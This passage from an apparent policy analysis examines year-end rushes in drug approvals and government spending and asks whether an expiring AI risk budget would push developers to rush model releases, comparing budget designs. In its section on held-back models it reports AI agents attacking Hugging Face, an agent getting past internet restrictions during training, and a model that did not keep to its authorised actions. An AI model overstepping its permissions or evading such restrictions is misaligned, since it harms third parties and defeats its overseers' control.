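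Approvals also bunch at the end of each month. American regulators approved 45.5% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in its other ten-day periods, and the figure elsewhere was 50.5%. (A little of this is arithmetic, because the last "ten days" run from the 21st to the end of the month, which is often eleven days.)

No budget or quota seems to explain the surge. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges its reviewers partly on how many applications they finish on time, within 300 days for most drugs and 180 for priority ones. These deadlines are counted from the date a company applies, so they fall throughout the year. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so an official trying to reach an annual total would rush then. Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers like to finish pending work before a new period starts.

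A salient date can therefore cause a rush even when nothing expires. If the same is true of AI, letting developers keep their unused allowance would not remove all the December pressure.

The American figure is smaller than the international one, and it is the safer guide to the effect of a date by itself. The EU, China and South Korea all end their fiscal years on 31 December, so the effects of the fiscal year and the calendar year can't be separated there. The international data also use launch dates for some approvals, and companies choose when to launch.

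Even in America, officials pay attention to the number of drugs approved each year. The FDA's commissioner issued a statement in December 2018 about a record number of approvals, and the agency cites its approvals when it asks Congress for money. Cohen and colleagues find that December is especially busy in years when regulators approved few drugs in earlier months. That could be a backlog, or it could be officials trying to improve a poor annual total, much as Oyer's salespeople chased a bonus threshold. Baumann's explanation for year-end spending, that officials put off tedious work, would also fit.

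### Holidays that differ by country

A December surge could have many causes unrelated to how reviewers work, so Cohen and colleagues looked at holidays that only some countries celebrate. American regulators approve more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving than in other weeks outside December, while regulators elsewhere approve slightly fewer. In the week before Lunar New Year, approvals rise in China, Japan and South Korea but not in America or Europe.

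If drug companies were simply finishing more drugs at certain times of year, the same weeks should be busy everywhere. Lunar New Year also moves between January and February, so an ordinary seasonal pattern would not follow it. The approvals do follow it, though the Asian result is only borderline significant. (Japan is an odd inclusion, since it has celebrated New Year on 1 January since the 1870s. If anything, that should make the effect look smaller.)

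### Are the December drugs less safe?

Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected adverse reactions to databases that American and European regulators keep. Cohen and colleagues compared drugs for the same disease that regulators approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than the others in both the American and European data. They could break the reports down by severity only in the American data.

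| Reports for US drugs approved in December, against other drugs | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions, same disease and year | +23% | 0% to +51% |
| All reactions, with fuller controls | +41% | +21% to +65% |
| Serious reactions, with fuller controls | +29% | +10% to +51% |
| Deaths, with fuller controls | +24% | +7% to +43% |

The percentages and intervals follow from the published coefficients and standard errors. The fuller controls include the number of prescriptions, because a widely used safe drug can gather more reports than a rarely used dangerous one. They also include the drug's priority status and how many generic drugs the FDA approved that month. Cohen and colleagues say that December drugs also lead to more hospitalisations and life-threatening incidents, but they give only a combined estimate for serious reactions.

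The intervals are probably too narrow, because a drug that treats several diseases appears several times in the data and the standard errors don't allow for that. In one check, US drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year have about 67% more reports of deaths, a statistically significant difference, even though American reviewers have no reason to hurry then. Cohen and colleagues discuss only the total for all reactions, where the difference is smaller and could be chance. With the fuller controls, drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving have more than three times as many reports as others. A long weekend seems unlikely to do so much more harm than the whole of December, so a few heavily reported drugs may be skewing these estimates.

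The December result varies with workload, roughly as one would expect if the same number of reviewers had more files to get through. When December's share of the year's approvals is 9 percentage points higher, each American drug approved in December has about 10% more reports, and the European figure is similar.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in America and Europe. The low figure assumes 77 drugs approved each December, about 1,200 adverse-reaction reports per drug, a 20% excess, and deaths making up 7.6% of reports. It is only a rough guide, because it also assumes that haste caused the whole excess and that the drugs caused every reported death. It doesn't count the patients who benefit from getting a good drug sooner. On the other hand, many adverse reactions are never reported.

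### Why a hurried reviewer says yes

A reviewer who runs out of time could just as easily reject a drug, and Cohen and colleagues use a small model to show how a deadline can lead to more approvals. The regulator knows the probability p that a drug is safe. It can approve the drug, reject it, or pay a cost d to wait and find out for certain. Approval is worth R to the regulator, and an unsafe drug costs it C, which is larger than R. It approves immediately if

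p > 1 − d / (C − R).

Suppose that R is 1, C is 5 and the loss from waiting is normally 0.2. The regulator then approves a drug at once only if it is at least 95% likely to be safe. If the loss from waiting is 0.4 in December, that threshold falls to 90%. If a drug is 92% likely to be safe, the regulator would study it further in November but approve it at once in December.

The release rule for AI developers leads to a similar result for a different reason. Near expiry, the developer has less to lose by using up risk, whereas in this model the reviewer has more to lose by waiting, and both effects could occur in the same December.

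The model also implies more rejections in December, because waiting becomes less attractive for poor drugs too. Nobody outside the agencies can check this, since the data don't show when regulators reject a drug. Cohen and colleagues think the pressure mostly favours approval, because everyone can see how many drugs an agency has approved, the harm from a bad one may take years to appear, and companies and patients complain about rejections.

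### A deadline for each drug

The FDA also works to formal deadlines. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it fees in return for faster decisions, and it has promised to decide 90% of applications on time. The limit is six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, ten months for other drugs, down from twelve. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but missing them could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

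Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Once the deadlines were in place, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no sixth-month peak before 1992. For ordinary drugs, a peak appeared in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when the deadline did, though it was less sharp after the move. Because the peaks appeared and moved with the deadlines, there is little doubt that the deadlines caused them.

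Whether the bunching made drugs less safe has been much more controversial. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. A boxed warning is a prominent notice of a severe danger on a drug's label.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, set out the agency's case in a letter to the journal. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed some too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon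 Before Deadlines*.

The correction cut the ratio from nearly five to three. That ratio is based on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful would change it a lot. An FDA official also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the corrected data the share is only 28%, so the two sides must have counted differently.

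### What the later studies found

Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in the 2012 paper, using 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 9 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

FDA staff, including Nardinelli, then published their own analysis of 219 drugs that companies submitted from late 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009 (Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*). They found no link between when in the review a drug was approved and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. With 30 warnings and 11 withdrawals in the sample, though, they could easily have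 missed a moderate effect.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (*JAMA*, 2017) did find a link. It covers 222 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Besides withdrawals, the study counts FDA safety communications, which are milder and more common, so it has more events to analyze. The researchers urged caution in interpreting the results, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics* (2017).

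| Study | Drugs | Approval near a deadline, against other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's 2008 study, as corrected | 314, approved 1993 to 2005 | 15% had a serious safety problem, against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993 to 2007 | 3.3 times the odds of a boxed warning, 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from 1997 and launched before 2010 | No link with boxed warnings or withdrawals |
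| *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* | 222, approved 2001 to 2010 | 1.9 times the rate of safety events (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05) |

Many of the same drugs appear in more than one study, so these results are not fully independent. Three of the four suggest more safety problems near a deadline, but the largest estimates are the least precise. At most, the evidence probably supports a moderate difference, closer to twofold than to sevenfold, and the FDA's own researchers did not find one.

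### Harder cases or hastier reviews?

Drugs approved just before a deadline may have more safety problems only because difficult applications take longer to review. In the *JAMA* study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, so a quick review evidently doesn't make a drug unsafe by itself. Easy applications probably go through fast, which could make late approvals look dangerous because more of them are difficult cases.

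Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and how many drugs already treated the same disease. They also matched deadline drugs with similar ones. They accept that these methods can't rule out differences they didn't measure. The comparison group gives their finding some support because it includes drugs that missed their deadlines, and if difficulty explained everything, some of the worst drugs should be in that group. But the group also includes the easy early approvals, so this support isn't conclusive.

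They also describe how haste might do harm, through rushed labels and less outside advice. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Regulators decide doses and warnings as well as approval, so even a drug that deserves approval can be released with a flawed label. The FDA also consulted its outside advisory committees less often after the deadlines took effect. Drugs approved just before a deadline seem to have had fewer of these consultations than other drugs, but the difference was significant in only one of two tests.

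Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators save difficult drugs for December. The December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and they had not spent unusually long under review. Companies also didn't seem to be timing applications for weak drugs to get decisions in a busy month. To get an on-time decision in December, a company would apply in February for an ordinary review or in June for a priority one, and applications don't surge in those months.

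That last test also counts slightly against the rush explanation. Drugs that were *due* for a decision in December had no more adverse reports than others. The FDA presumably did decide many of them that month, so if deciding in December is harmful, some of the harm should show up among these drugs. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, so the result gives some reason to doubt the rush explanation but doesn't refute it.

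### Reviewing AI models in December

The closest parallel is an assessment panel with a fixed staff, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes. Suppose the panel can properly assess two models a month, and six arrive at the start of December. If it finishes all six by the 31st, each gets a third of the usual attention. The drug evidence suggests the panel would be tempted to do this even if its staff gained nothing from the releases.

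The panel would probably be under more pressure than a drug regulator, because developers with expiring allowance would have a reason to submit their models together, whereas drug applications don't surge ahead of December. Giving each developer its own review date would spread out the panel's work. That might not relieve the pressure on each review, since the FDA's formal deadlines were already spread over the year and approvals still clustered just before them.

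An AI assessor who runs out of time has an option that a drug reviewer lacks. Because a charge is a number, the assessor can raise it to cover what the tests missed. But assessors may not be willing to do this while a developer is waiting.

Drug reviewers also start with better evidence than AI assessors do. A company has usually spent five to ten years on human trials before it applies, so a rushed reviewer can misread the results but can't shorten the trials. An AI developer may still be testing a model in the weeks before release, so a rush could leave the assessor with less evidence as well as less time to read it. Drug regulators can also respond to reports of harm by changing a drug's label or withdrawing it, but a correction like that would come too late after an AI catastrophe.

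The biggest difference is that drug regulators don't share in the profits from the drugs they approve, while AI developers still largely assess their own models. A developer's safety team in December would work for the company that gains from the release, and the company's managers could set both the launch date and the time allowed for tests. The drug studies don't show how much worse that would make the assessments, because none of them covers companies that approve their own products.

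## Do AI developers already time releases to dates?

AI release dates since 2023 don't bunch in December or at the ends of quarters. Several news reports describe companies hurrying releases, most clearly because of a rival, but in 2026 some companies also held models back over safety. This evidence covers only how developers respond to dates and pressures such as the end of a quarter, a new law or a rival's launch. Nobody seems to operate a fixed-window risk budget, so existing releases can't show what a developer does when its risk allowance is about to expire.

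### Release dates since GPT-4

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many benchmarks into a capability index and publishes the release date of each model it scores. A model sets a record if it scores higher than every earlier one. Between the releases of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, companies released record-setting models on 18 dates.

A broader count includes every date up to 13 August 2026 on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released at least one model listed in the table. A date counts twice if two of the companies released models that day. The expected figures assume that release dates are spread evenly over the calendar.

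| | Record-setting dates | All listed dates for the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 18 | 73 |
| In December | 2 (1.4 expected) | 5 (5.4 expected) |
| In the last seven days of a quarter | 1 (1.4 expected) | 6 (5.7 expected) |

Neither count shows bunching. GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November probably set records too, which would bring the total to 20 dates, still with two in December and one at the end of a quarter.

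Eighteen dates are too few to rule out a large effect. If a record-setting release were twice as likely on a December day as on any other day, the expected number of December records would rise to only 2.6, with about an even chance of seeing two or fewer. Four would be needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and a doubled rate would produce four or more only about a quarter of the time.

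The 73 dates are more informative. If the December release rate were double the usual rate, there would be only about a one in twenty chance of seeing five or fewer December releases. A rise of a third or a half could have gone undetected.

All five of those December releases came between the 11th and the 17th. An even spread would put two or three in the last two weeks of the month. The absence of any then could be chance, but Christmas is an obvious reason to avoid those weeks. If developers rushed to use a risk budget that expired on 31 December, they might therefore do so in the middle of the month.

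The record-setting dates also depend on small score differences and on whether models are dated by announcement or release. Claude Fable 5 scores slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch's table but slightly lower in a separate Epoch AI analysis, in which case Claude Fable 5 set no record. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Counting announcements instead of releases would move that record into December. It would also remove the only record set in the last week of a quarter, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, because that model scored lower than o3.

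### Reports of hurried launches

The previous sections suggest that a rush is more likely to take the form of less thorough testing, which can't be seen from a release date. The evidence on testing comes mostly from journalists' sources and the companies' replies.

The best-known reports are now fairly old. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to assess OpenAI's new models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

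GPT-4o's release is the closest of these cases to a calendar deadline shortening a safety review. But OpenAI chose the date itself, and may have chosen it with Google in mind. Epoch's table lists GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and a new version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the next day.

A rival's influence is clearer for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. That was 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro and only four weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reports that insiders described an urgent push to speed up development in response to Gemini 3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paused less important projects and moved teams to the company's main models. In a launch-day interview, he said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's performance measures "less than feared".

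The Storyboard18 account describes faster development but not shorter safety tests, and Altman's remark doesn't address testing. GPT-5.2 is one of the two December records in the table above. A researcher who had only the dates might have counted it as evidence of a year-end rush, but the reported cause was something Google did in November.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 before an independent check of its final safeguards was complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, couldn't properly check that the safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity method of getting round its cyber safeguards. This doesn't establish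 that a deadline was the reason OpenAI didn't wait, although Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 a week earlier.

Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores around the model's launch in September. One score was 98.6% in the draft that journalists received and 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI said that it always verifies its results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The late changes might be a sign of haste, but they don't show how long OpenAI spent on safety tests.

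### Models that companies held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the model after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *AI #188*, also attributes the decision to alignment failures, meaning that the model didn't behave as its developers intended.

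OpenAI also paused training twice. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during a training run, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

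Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta, too, had delayed a model, one in its Muse series, over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He had a reason to draw attention to the delay, because he was suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

None of this stopped new releases for long. Meta released Muse Wonder in October, the same week as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to thezvi's *AI #190*. It isn't clear whether Muse Wonder was the model Meta had delayed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra later that month.

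According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rates the cyber risk of the replacement model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as critical. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a high rating for its ability to speed up AI development. The company widened its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests before making the model available to subscribers.

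### What it costs to wait when nothing expires

Without a risk budget, the release rule has no shadow price, so these delays are evidence only about whether a developer's own expected losses can stop a release. Apparently they could for GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts against the most pessimistic prediction, that a developer with unused risk budget in December releases anything that fits within it.

But OpenAI lost fairly little by waiting. It released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it pitched as nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra at a much lower price, according to thezvi. It then had a new flagship on sale within about two months of shelving the old one. OpenAI gave up one version of a product and some weeks of sales, much less than it would lose by giving up the market to a rival, so a developer that accepts a two-month delay might not accept a year-long one.

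A risk budget with a fixed end date would give developers another reason to avoid some delays. In the earlier example, moving a release from December to January used up $3 billion of the developer's allowance for the new year. OpenAI faced no such loss when it dropped its October release. If it had, it might still have shelved a model that failed its tests so badly, but the decision could have been harder for a model with milder problems.

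OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny in the autumn of 2026 because its agents had already caused a public incident. A harmful release would have looked much worse then than in an ordinary year. In terms of the release rule, the company may have expected to bear a larger share of any harm. Developers will not necessarily be in the same position every December.

Public information also probably overstates how often developers delay releases compared with how often they rush them. A company can gain some credit by announcing that it held a model back, as Zuckerberg did, but it has reason to keep quiet about a test it cut short.

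### The European cut-off of 2 August 2025

The European Union's AI Act created something closer to a use-it-or-lose-it date. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but models released later have to comply from the start. A developer with a nearly finished model therefore had a reason to release it in July.

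The release dates in Epoch's table show no sign that developers timed releases to the cut-off. If each company is counted at most once per day, there were three releases in the 30 days before the cut-off and three in the 30 days starting on that date.

| Date in 2025 | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI | Grok 4 |
| 12 July | Moonshot | Kimi K2 |
| 25 July | Alibaba | New versions of Qwen3 |
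| 2 August | | *Cut-off* |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 5 August | OpenAI | Two gpt-oss models |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 family |

OpenAI would have had two more years to comply if it had released GPT-5 a week earlier, before the cut-off. Either the model wasn't ready, or OpenAI didn't think the extra time was worth hurrying for. Any late rush to beat the cut-off evidently didn't include this major launch.

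This is weak evidence, because the extra time may have been worth little. The European Commission couldn't fine developers of these models until August 2026, and a developer that had already decided to follow the EU's Code of Practice had even less to gain. Anthropic might also have been able to treat Opus 4.1 as an update to Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May, and keep the later deadline anyway. By contrast, the slack in a risk budget could be worth billions of dollars to a developer with a suitable model.

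Six releases are also far too few for a statistical test, and the table gives general release dates, which may differ from the date a model reached the EU. No well-known published study tests for bunching around the cut-off. A proper test would compare the weeks around 2 August 2025 with the same weeks in other years, and would look at companies that sell in Europe separately from those that don't.

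### Rivals or the calendar?

The evidence that developers time releases to rivals' launches is stronger than the evidence that they time them to calendar dates, though mainly because of one well-described case. Insiders said competition was the reason for rushing GPT-5.2. For GPT-4o, the reported pressure was to meet a launch date, but the company had set that date itself, and it fell a day before a Google release. No report describes a developer rushing because a quarter or a year was about to end.

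The release dates by themselves don't show much influence from rivals either. Two of the three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, released on the same day twice, on 5 August 2025 and 5 February 2026. About two such coincidences would be expected if the 73 releases had fallen on random weekdays.

A launch can also easily look like a response to a rival when it isn't, because nearly every launch comes soon after another developer's. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the lead on its index between GPT-4's release and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The pace continued in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

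The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it is to tell why a developer released a model when it did. Astra came out within weeks of Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* repeatedly compares Astra with Fable. OpenAI might have hurried to respond to Anthropic, but it had also lost its planned October release and needed a replacement, which would explain the timing just as well.

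If competition is the stronger pressure, a risk budget would add a deadline to an industry that already has reasons to hurry. The deadline and competition could reinforce each other, for instance if a rival launched a strong model in late November while a developer still had allowance to use. Competition could also make the deadline matter less by leaving developers little slack in December. The existing cases don't show which is more likely, because none involves an allowance.

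To find out, a researcher would need records that companies don't usually publish. The most useful would be each model's planned launch date, when the company set that date, when each safety test started and ended, and which tests the company dropped. The researcher would also need to know when the company expanded access to each model, since a few testers can get a model months before the public does. To separate the effect of the budget from the effects of Christmas and rivals' launches, the researcher would need developers whose budgets reset on different dates, much as Eichenauer used donors whose fiscal years ended in different months.

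Even with a budget in place, counting releases would be a slow way to detect a rush. A researcher would need about 115 releases to have an 80% chance of noticing that a December deadline had doubled the release rate. At their recent pace, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would take roughly four or five years to produce that many. Researchers would probably detect a problem sooner by tracking testing times, because they could check directly for each release whether the company had spent less time on safety than usual.

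Evaluators inside AI companies may soon be able to record test dates. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has said it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within the company. If they started logging test dates before any risk budget took effect, they could compare an ordinary year with the first December in which an allowance expired.

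## Which budget designs would weaken the rush, and what would each cost?

The best-tested way to reduce a year-end rush is to let an agency keep its unspent money. This would work less well for risk, because a developer could save up several years of allowance and use it all at once. Counting charges over a rolling window looks more promising, though it would need better estimates of risk. Nobody has tried any of these designs on AI risk, so the arguments for them rely on theory and on experience with budgets for money and pollution.

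### What happened when an agency could keep its money

In 1992 the US Justice Department got permission to move unspent money worth up to 4% of its annual revenue into a fund for technology and similar projects. It has up to five years to spend the money it moves, and it moved $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006. Liebman and Mahoney compared the share of each kind of contract spending that took place in the last week of the fiscal year.

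| Share of the year's spending in the last week | IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, the last-week share was 3.6 percentage points higher for IT than for everything else, while at the Justice Department it was 5.9 points lower for IT. The 9.5-point difference between those gaps is the estimated effect of rollover. Comparing the gaps controls for anything unusual about the department's spending or about IT in general, but not for anything peculiar to the department's IT. The contract data start in 2004, so the estimate can't be checked against the years before the department had the fund.

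There is much less evidence on quality. Only one of the department's 15 projects in the ratings data began in the last week of a year, and it had the highest rating of the 15. At other agencies, last-week projects scored 1.9 points below the rest. The result is statistically significant, but a single project can turn out well for many reasons.

Liebman and Mahoney also used their twelve-month model to estimate what rollover would be worth across the government. With full rollover, Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13% and still get the same value from its spending. Smaller reforms would achieve much of that gain.

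| Reform | Share of the gain from full rollover |
|---|---|
| One-month grace period for old money | 41% |
| Two-month grace period | 66% |
| Four-month grace period | 90% |
| Two-year budget | 70% |
| Three-year budget | 90% |

In the model, a grace period lets the agency use up its old money gradually, because the next year's budget has arrived by then and can cover emergencies. The rush therefore doesn't just move to the new deadline. The simulations assume that officials don't put work off, and that agencies aren't already saving money for later by holding it in flexible contracts.

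### If the authority takes the savings back

Rollover helps only if the agency expects to keep its savings on top of a normal budget. Suppose an agency that usually gets 100 saves 20. If Congress then grants it 80, the agency has 100 to spend next year, as it would have had anyway, and it has given up 20 of purchases for nothing. If the agency expects this, it won't save. This differs from the ratchet effect because Congress can count the savings towards the next budget without thinking the agency's needs have fallen.

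In the simulations, even a 25% chance that Congress leaves the savings alone produces more than half of the gain. Liebman and Mahoney suggest leaving the savings out of the standard budget tables to make them harder to find.

An AI authority could hardly hide a balance of unused catastrophic risk. It also shouldn't promise never to cut the allowance, because it would need to if tests showed that models were more dangerous than previously thought. It could promise never to treat low use as a reason for a cut, but developers would have no way to check why it had made one.

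Siemroth (2022), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, studies a case closer to an AI developer's, in which the agency benefits privately from spending that is worthless to its funder. Letting the agency keep everything it saves is usually best, but sometimes letting it keep only a share, such as 75%, is better.

One of Siemroth's examples, scaled to a budget of 100 a year, shows why. The agency's needs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, and a wasted dollar is worth 20 cents to it. With full rollover, an agency with no needs this year saves 60 and wastes 40. If it can keep only 80% of what it saves, it saves 62.5, because it has to set more aside for next year. If it can keep only half, it saves 40, and if it can keep 40% or less, it saves nothing. So a small deduction can reduce waste slightly, but a large one increases it.

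Liebman and Mahoney conclude instead that letting an agency keep only part of its savings is never the best rule. In their model, the agency and Congress agree on what purchases are worth, so taking part of the savings only discourages saving.

Governments mostly cap the amount that can be carried over instead. According to Siemroth, the UK lets large departments carry over 0.75% of their budgets and small ones up to 4%. Canada allows 5%, and *December fever rages* (Christl and Köppl-Turyna, 2017) proposes reserves of up to 3% for Austria. These caps are small compared with the 40% of its allowance that the developer in the risk ledger has left in December. With a 5% cap, it would carry over 0.05% of risk and still lose 0.35%.

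### Saved risk piles up

Siemroth argues that rollover has little downside, since at worst the agency wastes next year what it would have wasted this year. For a risk budget, delay may help a little, because safety research continues in the meantime, but rollover can also let a large amount of unspent budget build up.

A developer that leaves 0.4% unused in each of three years would carry 1.2% into the fourth. With the fourth year's new 1.0%, it could take on 2.2% in a single day. Its total over the four years would still be at most 4.0%, but an authority that had promised no more than 1% in any one year would have broken its promise. If the developer could carry over only 75% of its unused balance each year, it would start the fourth year with about 1.7%.

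Agencies also save for purposes the public shares, such as having money ready for an influenza outbreak. There are probably few emergencies in which the public would want a developer to have 2.2% of catastrophic risk ready to use. Society gains when risk allowance goes unused, but full rollover lets the developer use it later, which would undo that gain.

The smaller reforms have a similar problem. Under a four-month grace period, a developer that had released nothing for a year could use that year's allowance at the end of April, the current year's soon after and the next year's on 1 January, for a total of 3.0% in about eight months. A three-year budget would let it use 3.0% in one day, or 6.0% in the two days around a reset.

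### The ledger under six designs

The developer in the ledger has a 1.0% allowance and made releases of 0.3% each in March and September, so it has 0.4% left in December. The table shows the case where it releases nothing that month. The last column gives the most risk that any developer could take on within two weeks, however long it had saved its allowance.

| Design | Room in December | Room on 1 January | Most possible in two weeks |
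|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Full rollover | 0.4% | 1.4% | No fixed limit |
| Rollover capped at 0.25% | 0.4% | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Twelve-month rolling window | 0.4% | 0.4%, rising to 0.7% in March | 1.0% |
| Equal monthly limits | 0.083%, but neither earlier release would have fitted | 0.083% | 0.17% |
| Fee of $3 billion per 0.1% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Full rollover removes the reason to hurry in December, but it still allows a surge. The developer can take on 1.4% risk in the weeks around New Year, just as it can when unused budget expires.

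If the developer has 0.4% left and can carry over at most 0.25%, only 0.15% expires, so it has a reason to rush out a release with a 0.1% risk but not one with a 0.4% risk. It also has a reason to finish each year with exactly 0.25% left. The authority would have to check old estimates before letting anyone carry a balance forward. For example, if the March release actually carried a 0.5% risk, the developer has only 0.2% left to carry.

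### A rolling window

A rolling window does not reset on 1 January. The developer has 0.4% of room in December, January and February. In March, the charge for last year's first release turns a year old and drops out of the total, so the room rises by 0.3 percentage points.

A rolling window weakens the rush both before and after New Year. If the developer uses 0.1% on a minor model in December, it has 0.1% less for the next twelve months, when it may want it for a better model, so the shadow price doesn't fall to zero just because the year is ending. A rolling window also prevents any developer from taking on more than 1.0% in *any* twelve months, which a calendar window does not.

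A rolling window gives developers a new incentive to release a model on the day an old charge drops out. If their past releases fell on different dates, these small rushes would be spread through the year. But if the scheme starts on 1 January with full room for everybody, competition could lead every developer to use all of it that month. Nobody could then release again until the following January, when they would all get their room back at once, and the rolling window would behave much like a fixed one. The authority could avoid this by counting releases from the year before the scheme began, or by raising the limit in monthly steps over the first year.

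A rolling window also makes dates and corrections matter more. Developers would want their charges dated as early as possible so that the charges left the window sooner, and people would argue about how to date models that became dangerous during training. If assessors raised the estimate for the March release by 0.2% in October, the developer would have 0.2% less room until the following March, whereas under expiry it would have a full allowance again in January.

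### Monthly limits

Strict monthly limits would prevent a December rush, but they would also rule out the developer's ordinary releases. Dividing the 1.0% budget into twelve equal parts gives about 0.083% a month, which is too little for a 0.3% release. The developer could make one if it were allowed to save four months of allowance, but that would be rollover again.

Monthly limits suit the risk that builds up while a model is in service. A model with a risk of 0.3% a year adds 0.025% a month, so a developer could run three such models but not four. But monthly limits would create twelve small deadlines a year, and a developer with a little room left might loosen its monitoring in the last days of each month. The authority would also need new estimates every month, precise enough to tell a total of 0.075% from one of 0.1%, and present methods seem far from that precise.

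### A fee for each unit of risk

A fee keeps the price of risk the same all year. If it were set at $3 billion per 0.1%, the June price in the earlier example, the developer would hold back the $2 billion model in both June and December. The $300 million safety programme would pay for itself in either month.

The drawback of a fee is that it doesn't limit total risk. Twenty models that each earned $4 billion and carried a 0.1% risk would all be worth releasing, and together they would use twice the yearly allowance. To set the fee well, the authority would also need to put a dollar value on the harm from a catastrophe, which a budget doesn't require. And developers would gain from understating their charges all year, because hiding 0.1% of risk would save $3 billion in any month.

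A fee could work better on top of a budget. The limit would cap the total, and the fee would mean companies still had to pay to use leftover allowance. A fee of $1.5 billion per 0.1%, half the June price, would be enough in the earlier example. The authority could create the same incentive by buying back unused allowance at that price, but then a company with no models could collect $15 billion a year.

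According to Siemroth, Baumann has suggested making late spending more expensive than early spending to counteract officials' habit of putting work off. For a risk budget, that would mean charging a fee that rises through the year. The fee would have to rise gradually, because a jump on 1 December would cause a rush in November.

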